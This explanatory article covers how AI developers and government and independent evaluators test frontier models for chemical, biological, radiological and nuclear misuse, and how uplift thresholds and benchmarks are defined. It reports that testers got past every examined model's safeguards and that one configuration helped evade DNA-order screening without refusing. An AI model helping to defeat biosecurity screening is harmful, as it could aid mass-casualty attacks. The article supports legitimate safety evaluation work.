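# Capability evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse: what they measure and how experts rank them

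## What CBRN capability evaluations are and who runs them

A CBRN capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. AI companies run these tests on their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems available, usually before release. Government institutes and independent research groups also run them. The results help a company decide what safeguards a model needs before the public can use it.

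The four kinds of weapon have little in common beyond the scale of the harm they can do. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) distinguish them by how they injure. Chemical weapons are toxic substances that disrupt how the body works. Biological weapons are living organisms, or toxins they produce, that cause disease, death or contamination. Radiological weapons expose people to radiation or radioactive contamination without a nuclear explosion. Nuclear weapons release energy by splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, producing blast, heat and radiation. The study considered only scenarios aimed at a hundred or more casualties.

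Much of the relevant science is already public, so a model that only repeats published facts adds little. Gupta and colleagues are concerned with what a person does with the facts. A model might cut the time, skill or judgement a non-expert needs to turn scattered information into a coherent plan. It might also stand in for some tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Evaluators call the resulting gain in a person's ability "uplift" and measure it against what the same person could do with other available tools.

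An attack has many stages, and a would-be attacker can fail at any of them. Specialists call the sequence from intention to harm a threat chain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, divides the biological chain into ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification. A model could help with some of these stages but not others.

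The person in question is often a novice with little or no training in the relevant science, though each study sets its own definition. For their biological scenarios, Gupta and colleagues required at least one completed college course in a field such as microbiology and excluded anyone with a degree in the life sciences. Developers also worry about trained experts and well-funded groups. Fully autonomous attacks are a more speculative concern. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own.

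### Capability, safeguards and harm

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, or can help a person do. Public discussion often confuses this with what the model will do with its safeguards on and with how much harm would follow. Testers need a version of the model that does not refuse, because a model that declines to answer a virology question scores zero whether or not it could have answered. A determined user may also find a way around the refusals. Developers therefore often keep low-refusal versions for testing.

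Safeguard evaluations measure what a model will do, which can differ greatly from what it is able to do. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a recent example. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several configurations of OpenAI's flagship model, which shared one underlying model but differed in their training and surrounding safeguards. One task measured whether the model could defeat the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The configuration without biological safeguards refused nothing and scored 69.8%, while those with the full production safeguards refused every request. An early version with only the classifiers switched off (these are separate programs that screen requests and answers) refused just 2.1% of the time. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

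Models can also refuse too much. To do well on SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark, a model must answer harmless prompts as well as refuse dangerous ones. The benchmark contains 542 prompts in three tiers of risk, according to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). Testers at the UK AI Security Institute found ways past the safeguards of every system they examined, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, although getting past one model's safeguards took about 40 times as much expert effort as it did for another model released six months earlier.

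Whether a model's capability leads to harm also depends on the user's other resources. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes these resources as rungs on a ladder, and the point at which an attack becomes feasible for a particular actor as a gate. Every actor starts with some rungs, such as money, training, equipment or colleagues. A model can add others, mainly knowledge and planning, but not all of them. An ordinary user who gets an explanation of uranium enrichment from a model still has no centrifuges or fissile material. The same explanation could matter more to a state with a civilian nuclear industry, which already has many of the rungs that user lacks.

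Biology also has physical barriers, though they are lower. CSIS contrasts two studies. In one, a model helped non-experts write feasible laboratory protocols. In the other, a 153-person laboratory trial, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether participants completed a multi-stage task. A person who could carry out an attack may never try, so an estimate of harm also needs to account for how many people would want to and how likely they are to succeed outside a test.

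### Three families of evaluation

The Frontier Model Forum sorts evaluation methods in biology into benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes much the same three methods for CBRN and cyber misuse.

Benchmarks test the model alone on a fixed set of questions or tasks. Evaluators score the answers the same way each time, often by machine, so they can compare models. Some benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of laboratory knowledge. Others are agentic, meaning the model must use software tools to complete a task with many steps. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an agentic benchmark in which Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could complete by itself, with harmless organisms standing in for dangerous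 ones.

In expert red teaming, specialists play the attacker. They question the model at length and adapt to its answers, so they can find dangers that benchmark designers didn't anticipate. The method's weakness is that a team with different skills or more time may reach different findings. Zhang stresses how sensitive the results are to the people and resources involved.

Human uplift trials, the main use of what the Forum calls controlled studies, test people instead. One group works on a task with a model, while a comparison group has only ordinary tools, usually internet search. The difference between the groups' results is the estimate of what the model added. Participants may write a plan, solve problems at a computer or work at a laboratory bench. These trials come closest to measuring what evaluators worry about, a person getting further than they otherwise would, but they are slow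 and expensive.

The Forum's table of public biology evaluations from 2023 and 2024 has 18 entries, though the Forum does not claim it is complete. Twelve entries used benchmarks, six used red teaming and six used controlled studies, with some combining two methods. Cost probably explains much of this early pattern.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* sets out a sequence that starts with the tests that need the fewest resources. Developers first compare a new model with an older one they already judged safe enough. If the new model is clearly more capable, they test for bottlenecks, the skills whose absence would stop an attacker. If they find no bottleneck that would still stop an attacker who has the model, they may simulate a large part of the threat chain, using safe substitutes for anything dangerous. In practice the stages overlap, and a developer may run an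 uplift trial early to check whether a supposed bottleneck is real.

### Who runs the evaluations

Developers do much of the testing. They have the earliest access to a model and know best how to get its full performance out of it, which evaluators call elicitation. They also have private test material. Turner reports that for GPT-6.2, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and tested whether the model could predict which hypotheses the experiments would support. But a developer that tests its own product has a commercial interest in the result. The Forum recommends some separation between the people who build a model and those who assess it, which helps, though both still work for the same company.

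In Britain the main government evaluator is the UK AI Security Institute. It has tested models since November 2023, at first as the AI Safety Institute, and took its present name in 2025. By the end of that year it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, with methods that run from automatic question sets to uplift studies. Its scientists shared most of the findings only within government and with AI companies, as the UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges. Even the public report withholds the details of high-risk tasks, a sensible precaution that also makes the results harder for outsiders to check. (The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab, new in autumn 2026, has a different job: its initial work is on detecting outbreaks and speeding up vaccines and treatments.)

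The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Specialists from across the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, which few private evaluators could offer. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier. Participation is voluntary, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

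Independent groups do much of the remaining work. SecureBio writes biology benchmarks and tests models before release. RAND, a large American research organisation, has run red-team studies of biological attack planning and has a team on AI and biology. Active Site ran the 2025 laboratory trial, and *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis of the trial participants' conversations with the models. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) lists about twenty organisations that do or fund work in AI and biosecurity, including Epoch AI, METR and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

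Outside assessors can bring different methods as well as a second opinion. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes assessments in which external parties examine a developer's safety claims using techniques they choose themselves. How much they can do depends on access and time. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. SecureBio had time to find the missing refusals and see them fixed, but would not have had time to recruit and train novices for a laboratory trial.

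People also move between these institutions. Steph Guerra, a biosecurity researcher at RAND, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that she previously worked at NIST, building up the US government's capacity to evaluate models. Such moves spread scarce expertise, but they may also spread the same assumptions. If two evaluators learned the work together, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

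### From a result to a safeguard

A capability threshold is a level of capability, described in advance, that a developer would consider too dangerous without stronger protection. An example is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training create and deploy a CBRN weapon. The developer tests each new model for signs of that capability. If the model has it, the developer must put the promised safeguards in place or hold back the release. Zhang calls these if-then commitments. It is hard to determine whether a model has reached the threshold, because no benchmark score translates directly into an ability to build a weapon, and somebody has to judge whether the evidence is enough.

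Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, shaped this practice. OpenAI had already used expert red teaming for GPT-4 that year, and the UK institute began testing in November. In 2024, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and RAND all reported controlled studies in biology, and the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before release. The AI Seoul Summit in May of that year established the expectation that developers would publish safety frameworks. The Active Site trial followed in 2025, and the first public overview of the British results appeared on 18 December (UK government, 2025). By April 2026, twelve developers had published frameworks, nearly all with triggers for CBRN capabilities, though Zhang found that their descriptions of likely attackers concentrated on chemical and biological threats. By late 2026,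 a flagship release such as GPT-6.2 came with agentic biology tests, outside assessors and separate checks of several safeguard configurations, whereas the Forum lists only red teaming for GPT-4.

### What experts contribute

Subject-matter experts, meaning specialists in the relevant science, in weapons or in terrorism, have several roles in these evaluations. They write the tests. For example, PhD-level specialists wrote the BioTIER prompts and had to decide which biology is harmless and which is dangerous enough to withhold. Experts also take the tests to provide a baseline for the model's score. On the UK institute's open-ended questions, that baseline was only 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, so a model can beat the experts and still get many answers wrong.

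Experts grade answers that machines cannot grade reliably. Gupta and colleagues had participants write attack plans, which separate technical and operational panels graded without knowing which participants had used a model. The panels scored accuracy and completeness and estimated the probability that each stage would succeed, which is a kind of forecast.

In forecasting proper, specialists, and sometimes generalists with a record of accurate prediction, estimate how much more likely an attack would become if a model could pass a given test. The Forum lists structured surveys of this kind as one way to interpret a simulation, but acknowledges that the field has no agreed method for converting the results of even the most realistic test into a numerical estimate of risk.

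Finally, experts rank which bottlenecks matter most, because nobody has the money or laboratory time to test every skill at every stage of four threat chains. A wrong choice can be hard to notice afterwards. The Forum gives the example of a model that fails a test of devising new biological threats, a skill experts had identified as a bottleneck, but could still help an attacker in a way nobody had tested.

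## Uplift: the quantity that evaluations try to measure

Whichever skill the experts choose to test, the developer wants to know the uplift, which is how much further a person gets with the model than without it. Uplift depends on five things that the evaluators must specify: the actor, the baseline, the task, the measure of success and the time allowed. Two studies of the same model that differ on any one of these can report very different uplift without either being wrong.

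Uplift depends partly on the actor. A clear explanation may help a biology student a lot but add nothing for a specialist who already knows the material. Zhang proposes describing actors by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon. RAND researchers whom Zhang cites warn that even small differences in participants' expertise and resources can have large, unexpected effects on their performance.

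The baseline is whatever the same person could use instead of the model. Suppose that 30% of novices complete a task with a new model, 10% with internet search and 25% with last year's model. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points over search but only 5 over last year's model.

Measured uplift depends on the task, because writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out. CSIS contrasts a protocol-writing study with the Active Site laboratory trial. In the protocol-writing study, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of success of people who had only the internet, while the laboratory trial found no significant effect. The two studies also had different participants, so the task may not explain the whole difference in results.

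Evaluators also have to decide what counts as success. In the Active Site trial, people with access to models tended to get further through the intermediate steps, so measuring progress shows more uplift than measuring completion. CSIS would also count gains in speed, scale, reliability or concealment. The result can also depend on the pass mark. If a model raises a typical plan's score from 50 points to 65, evaluators will find a large uplift with a pass mark of 60 and almost none with a pass mark of 70.

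Measured uplift can depend on how long a study runs. Suppose a task takes novices ten weeks without a model and six weeks with one. If the study ends after eight weeks, everyone with the model will have finished and nobody else will have. If it ends after four weeks or twelve, the groups will look the same, because either nobody or everybody will have finished. Evaluators face a similar choice when they test a model alone and let it try repeatedly. Zhang asks whether one success in five attempts or one in a hundred better reflects the time and money an attacker has.

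### Difference and ratio

With those five things fixed, let p(model) be the probability that the actor succeeds with the model, and p(baseline) the probability that the same actor succeeds without it. There are two common ways to compare them:

Difference = p(model) − p(baseline)

Ratio = p(model) / p(baseline)

They can rank the same results in opposite orders, as this invented example shows.

| Invented task | Without the model | With the model | Difference | Ratio |
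|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 1% | 4% | 3 percentage points | 4 |
| Moderate task | 40% | 55% | 15 percentage points | about 1.4 |

The hard task has the more alarming ratio. But if 10,000 people attempt each task, the model adds 300 successes on the hard task and 1,500 on the moderate one. The number of newly capable people is the difference multiplied by the number of people who try. (Strictly this is a net figure, since a model can also mislead someone who would otherwise have succeeded.)

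The ratio becomes important when each task is only one stage of a threat chain. Suppose an attack has two stages, and an unaided person has a 1% chance of passing one and a 40% chance of then passing the other. About 0.4% of people, or 40 in 10,000, would pass both. If a model raises the 1% to 4%, the total rises to 160. If it instead raises the 40% to 55%, the total rises to only 55. Help with the hard stage adds far more people because the probability of completing the whole chain rises by the same ratio as the probability of passing the stage. The difference still gives the number of additional people who succeed, but only if evaluators calculate it for the whole chain.

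Ratios are also unstable when successes are rare. If each group has 100 people, with one success in the comparison group and four in the other, the ratio is 4. If one more person in the comparison group succeeded by chance, the ratio would fall to 2, while the difference would fall only from 3 percentage points to 2. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio is undefined.

Some studies report odds instead, meaning the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The 4.7 in the protocol study is a ratio of odds, which readers can easily mistake for a ratio of probabilities. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 raises a 1% chance to about 4.5%, so the two ratios are nearly the same in that case. But it raises a 40% chance to about 76%, which is less than double. Without the baseline rate, a reader can't tell how many more people succeeded.

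### Knowledge, explanation and risk

A model can know a great deal and provide no uplift. For example, a novice whose experiment has failed might ask a model why but describe the wrong symptom. Even if the model knows the real cause, its answer would be correct for the symptom described and useless to the novice. A test of the model's knowledge would still mark that answer correct. Conversely, a model with gaps in its knowledge might help a disorganised person plan the work and keep going.

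An expert-level explanation is closer to uplift but still different from it. Even if a specialist judges a model's account of a technique to be as good as her own, the account doesn't help a reader who already understood the technique or one who has no laboratory. It may also do little for someone with a laboratory if the hard part is tacit knowledge. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold that requires more than explanation. The model must "functionally substitute" for a scarce specialist, so that a team could complete the work from design to deployment without recruiting one.

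Risk can be high where uplift is low, because it also depends on who would attack and how much harm they could do. A model that raises a capable and determined group's chance of success from 60% to 61% gives very little uplift, but the group is extremely dangerous with or without the model. A model may also help defenders, so CSIS wants evaluators to ask about defence as well.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. They say developers use it anyway because estimates of the likelihood and impact of rare catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions. These estimates also tend to span a very broad range, which is hard to turn into a limit that a company must not exceed.

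### How developers word their thresholds

Companies usually draw the line at a capability threshold, and most of these thresholds describe uplift but leave some of the five things unspecified. Zhang collected the wording that twelve developers used for attackers as of April 2026. The table below shows five of them, with Anthropic's entry updated to version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July.

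| Developer and version | Expertise of the actor | Resources of the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, February 2025 | Not a subject-matter expert | None given |
| Anthropic, July 2026: non-novel weapons | Basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science or engineering degree | An individual or group |
| Anthropic, July 2026: novel weapons | Support from recent PhDs from top international programmes | A team with millions of dollars |
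| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | None given | Low to medium |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Medium skill, such as a science or engineering education; also experts with PhD-level education | None given |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Basic relevant technical background; also experts | None given |

Amazon describes the actor by expertise and Google DeepMind by resources, so their thresholds are hard to compare. A biologist with a PhD and no money fits only Google DeepMind's description, while a rich amateur fits Amazon's but perhaps not Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's novice has some relevant training and Anthropic's least-skilled actor may have a degree, so neither is a randomly chosen member of the public.

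Anthropic and OpenAI both separate known weapons from novel ones. Anthropic's lower threshold is a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Its threshold for novel weapons concerns harm comparable to or worse than COVID-19, and expertise that perhaps only hundreds of people have. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the High threshold covers meaningful help that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. The Critical threshold includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to severe risks.

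Anthropic has changed its description of the skilled attacker. According to its policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), it added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. By April 2026 the policy's example was a moderately resourced team backed by experts. In May the company revised the threshold for novel weapons again to better match the threat it had in mind, and the attacker is now a well-resourced team. Anthropic might learn little about one of these actors from a test designed for another.

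The thresholds are vaguest about how much a model must help. A critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the High threshold leaves unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The required difference between p(model) and p(baseline) could therefore be anything from one ten-thousandth to nearly one. Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" is unclear in the same way, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

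The problem extends beyond these two companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, and they often used words such as "severe" without conditions an outsider could measure. Raman and colleagues recommend that developers identify "minimal" and "substantial" increases in risk by comparing them with appropriate base cases. That would help, but somebody would still have to choose the base cases and decide how large an increase is substantial.

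### Novices or experts

Researchers also disagree about whose uplift matters most. Those who worry about novices point out that far more people lack specialist training than have it. If a similar share of each group wants to cause mass casualties, most would-be attackers are novices, and at present almost all of them would fail. Experts already have much of what a model could offer, so in this view it would help them less. Google DeepMind seems to share part of this view, since its framework, as Zhang quotes it, treats low to medium resourced actors as likely to get the most uplift.

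A calculation with invented figures shows how strong the argument from numbers can be. Suppose there are 100 million novices and 100,000 experts, and one person in a million in each group would attempt an attack. On average, 100 novices and 0.1 experts would make an attempt. If a model raises each novice's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points and each expert's by 20, it adds an expected 0.1 successes among novices and 0.02 among experts. The novice total is five times as large, even though the increase per novice is 1/200 of the increase per expert.

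People who worry about experts reject some of these inputs. Trained people know what to ask a model and can recognise a bad answer, so they should benefit from a given model before novices do. They may need help with only one missing skill instead of the whole project, and they are more likely to have a laboratory. In the calculation above, experts become the larger concern if an expert's success is more than five times as harmful as a novice's, which seems possible if experts can attempt weapons that novices can't.

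Past attacks give this side some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a senior US Army biodefence researcher. But we can't tell from a handful of cases how common such people are, and past attackers may have been trained because untrained people had no chance of succeeding, a barrier that a model might lower.

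A recent project shows why skilled users may get more from AI. According to CSIS, researchers used specialised AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, tested nearly 300 and obtained 16 working viruses. The project needed expert researchers, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening. It had no comparison group, so it doesn't measure uplift, but a novice probably wouldn't get far with the same tools.

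The better argument for testing experts is that if a company waits for novices to succeed in a trial, the model may already have been helping partly trained people for some time. The usual objection is that experts differ so much in experience that evaluators struggle to establish what they can do unaided. To address this, evaluators could have each expert do one task with the model and a comparable task without it, with half starting with the model, and then compare each person's two results. Alternatively, they could randomly assign experts to work with or without the model, using enough people that the differences in experience roughly even out, though recruiting a hundred experts would be expensive.

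Those who focus on novices can accept the point about timing and still hold that the danger is greatest when a capability reaches the general public. Nobody has good figures for how many novices or experts would attack, so that part of the dispute will probably remain open. But the case for including experts in tests is strong, because a company that tests only novices could miss the earliest uplift.

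### What happens as the baseline rises

Most trials compare a model with internet search, but a real attacker in 2026 can also use older models, including capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run privately. Zhang reports that in a 2025 assessment by OpenAI, the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on tests of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Other leading open-weight models did about as well. Zhang also cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed models by six months to a year.

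The argument for including existing models in the baseline is that if a person can already get certain help from a model on their own computer, a company that releases a similar model adds little danger. Researchers call this added danger the marginal risk. The argument is especially strong for open-weight models because no one can recall them, whereas a company can withdraw an older closed model or strengthen its safeguards.

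A moving baseline can hide a large change. In another invented example, a novice's chance of completing a task is 5% with search and rises by 8 percentage points with each new generation of models.

| Generation | Chance with the model | Gain over the previous option | Ratio to the previous option | Gain over search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13% | 8 points | 2.6 | 8 points |
| Second | 21% | 8 points | 1.6 | 16 points |
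| Third | 29% | 8 points | 1.4 | 24 points |
| Fourth | 37% | 8 points | 1.3 | 32 points |

If a company set its threshold at a gain of 10 points over the best existing option, no generation would cross it, even though the novice's chance of success would rise more than sevenfold. The second generation would cross it if the gain were measured against search instead. The ratio to the best existing option is even more misleading than the gain in points, because it falls steadily while the gain stays the same.

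Two companies avoid this by fixing the baseline to a date. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a hypothetical world in which the best AI models available are those of 2023. A fixed baseline captures the total change since that date, but it gets harder to test against as the years pass. Evaluators can't easily recreate the internet of 2021, and search engines now place AI-written answers above their results, so even a group restricted to search may get some help from a model.

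A moving baseline also affects what companies do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that, under the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, the company would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken across the industry when companies measure risk relative to one another. Each release raises the baseline for the next, and no single company is responsible for the total. Anthropic's published risk reports could counter some of this. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says they are meant to describe the overall picture candidly, including models that pose a real risk but add little to what competitors' models already make possible.

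Measuring against both baselines would be more informative. A trial could give one group search alone, another an older open-weight model and another the new model. Comparing the new model against search alone would show how much AI helps the actor in total, and comparing it against the older model would show how much the release adds. The second comparison would need many participants, because the number required grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference the trial has to detect. In the invented example, detecting the fourth generation's 8-point gain over the third would take about sixteen times as many people as detecting its 32-point gain over search.

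## Tests given to the model alone

Trials that can detect a small difference need many participants, so evaluators usually begin with tests that need none. A good score on one of these tests shows that the model has a skill an attacker would need, but not that it provides uplift.

### Turning a threat chain into questions

Experts usually divide the threat chain into skills and write questions about each one. The designers then check that a web search doesn't answer the questions, have specialists take the test to set a human baseline, and settle the scoring rule.

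The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3), which covers only attacks with bacteria, is a well-documented example, although it handles the baseline differently. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, describe how they outlined such an attack and asked ten biosecurity specialists what was missing or wrong. The revised outline had nine broad categories and 27 smaller elements, and ran from the decision to seek a weapon, through production and delivery, to avoiding discovery. The same specialists then listed 117 tasks that an attacker might carry out, classed each as essential or merely helpful, and estimated how much an AI model could help with it.

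Seven specialists and eight people with little or no technical background in biology then wrote questions that an attacker might ask. Each task went to at least three writers, and the tasks where AI seemed likely to help most went to five. Non-specialists took part because novices ask different questions, often about things an expert wouldn't think to explain. The writers produced 2,991 questions, which the team cut to 1,361 by removing duplicates, unclear questions, questions about terrorism in general and questions that people could easily answer without AI.

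Evaluators still have to turn questions into prompts they can give to a model. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) report generating more than 7,000 candidate prompts, some from red teaming and some from existing benchmarks. They removed duplicates and prompts that failed a quality check or were too easy to answer with ordinary search tools, which left 1,010.

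*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) gives four reasons a prompt could survive the search check: the information might not be on the web, it might need analysis that simple searches can't provide, it might be available but take hours to collect, or the search might return a wrong answer. A search engine with AI built in may now collect in a minute what took a person hours in 2025, so evaluators need to repeat the check from time to time.

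B3 uses the search check instead of a human baseline. The check shows that a prompt was hard for someone with a search engine, but not how well a specialist would have answered it. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI agents, lists precisely specified human baselines among its design principles because readers need them to interpret what a new model adds.

The benchmark's structure also depends on how the experts picture an attack. As far as Ackerman and colleagues know, nobody who builds these benchmarks has developed or carried out a biological attack, so the designers must reason from past cases. If they overlook a route, the benchmark will have no questions about it. Outsiders would struggle to spot the gap because the team shows its ordered task list only to vetted users, for fear that it could serve as a blueprint.

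Even a well-made test needs a stated purpose, because without one a reader can't tell what a high score should change. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations, gives sample wording for developers. In the sample, a developer says it is worried about novices who can't perform specialised laboratory techniques, so it tests whether the model can troubleshoot experiments.

### Knowledge questions and the marking rule

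Multiple-choice questions are the furthest from practical work. Li and colleagues published an influential early set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), in 2024. Its 1,273 biosecurity questions test whether a model can recall facts close to hazardous knowledge. Developers can still use it as a low-effort first screen. Stelling and colleagues quote the safety framework of the Emirati AI company G42, which lists WMDP's biology questions among its preliminary tests and reserves questions about weapons development for a more detailed stage.

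A total score on a test like this doesn't show how a model's correct answers are spread across topics. Ackerman and colleagues imagine two models that each answer 100 questions, ten on each of ten topics. One gets four right on every topic, for a total of 40. The other gets everything right on five topics and nothing on the rest, for a total of 50. The totals are similar, but only the second model has complete coverage of any topic. A model could fail three quarters of a test and still be dangerous if the quarter it got right added up to full instructions for one task.

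SecureBio's newer knowledge tests use a stricter format. Each question has between four and ten statements, and the model must select all the true ones. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sets out the marking rule, called exact match:

Accuracy = questions with exactly the right selection / all questions

The model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones, which makes lucky guesses much less likely. A random guess on an ordinary multiple-choice question with four options is right 25% of the time. With four statements to accept or reject, there are 16 possible selections, so a random guess is right about 6% of the time. With ten statements, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

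The rule also makes human experts look worse than they are. Suppose every question has five statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 73% of the time. If her errors are independent, she gets all five right on only about 21% of questions (0.73⁵ ≈ 0.21). On the same assumption, a model that judges 88% of the statements correctly would score about 53%. The model is clearly better, but the virologist's 21% isn't the share of her subject that she knows.

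Reflection AI ran four SecureBio tests on 13 open-weight models, including its own, Beam. Beam and two Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored highest.

| Test | Skill | Questions | Marking | Human experts | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory biology | 200 | Exact match | Median below 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
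| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | Practical virology | 107 | Exact match | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens of concern | 100 | Exact match | Median below 31% | 61% (Beam) |
| World-Class Biology | Research problems that need rare expertise | 96 | Rubric | Mean below 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

The comparison favours the experts in at least two rows, because on the molecular biology and human pathogen tests they answered questions matched to their own specialities, while the models answered every question. All 13 models still beat the experts on the human pathogen test, where the lowest model score was 48.3%.

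### Protocol errors and troubleshooting

ProtocolQA, part of a 2024 benchmark called LAB-Bench, is closer to laboratory work. The model reads a protocol that contains an error and must work out what would fix it. This tests whether the model can apply knowledge to a procedure, though only on paper. OpenAI turned 108 of the multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones so that a model can't find the answer by eliminating bad options.

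In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8% on this version, compared with 54% for experts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes the test as approaching saturation. That is hard to reconcile with a ten-point gap, unless many of the remaining questions are flawed or ambiguous.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical troubleshooting in virology. Specialists wrote questions about laboratory methods and failed experiments, and left out explicitly hazardous material. The July 2026 version has 279 questions, 172 of which require the model to interpret an image. Evaluators value the VCT as a test of tacit knowledge, which might be hard for a model to learn from published papers because they seldom describe what went wrong.

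Anterola and colleagues put the best models at about 52% on the VCT and experts at about 22%. They rate it as the main public indicator of this kind of knowledge. The 56.4% that GLM-5.2 scored isn't directly comparable, since Reflection AI left out the image questions. It does show that people can now download a model that answers written virology questions far better than the experts who took the test. (Researchers have also asked experts to forecast when models would pass it.)

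The questions describe each problem accurately, so they don't test whether a model could help a novice who reports the wrong symptom.

### Long answers

Some tests ask for long written answers, because someone planning an attack wouldn't give the model a list of statements to choose from. Experts write a rubric for each question, listing what a good answer must contain and sometimes which errors count against it. These tests measure whether the model can produce a useful explanation itself, which is harder than recognising one.

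The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that OpenAI used such questions, which it designed with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents. The questions covered every main stage from ideation to release. Anterola and colleagues exclude the set from their main indicators because OpenAI acknowledges that newer models have saturated it.

World-Class Biology is harder. Its 96 questions, grouped into 46 research scenarios, require the model to interpret experimental findings and combine ideas from several fields. Kimi K3 scored 47.9%, more than three times the reference score for biologists with PhDs. But Reflection AI had three AI models decide by majority vote whether each answer met the rubric, and all three belonged to model families in the comparison. Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b each voted on their own answers. Requiring a majority limits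 the effect of this, but it would have been better to use graders that weren't taking the test.

B3 uses human graders. In its pilot, Ackerman and colleagues gave 942 answers from an unnamed open model to 15 specialists in microbiology, biodefence and covert operations. Each graded 200 to 400 answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty and hazard to the public, and estimated how likely a user would be to accept each one.

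The results depend heavily on the scoring rule. On a ten-point scale, the answers averaged 7.3 for accuracy, 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for hazard. About 88% scored at least 6 for accuracy, but only 10% scored at least 6 on all three measures, and 1% scored at least 8 on all three. The team's report card therefore gives the model an F for accuracy and an A on the combined measure.

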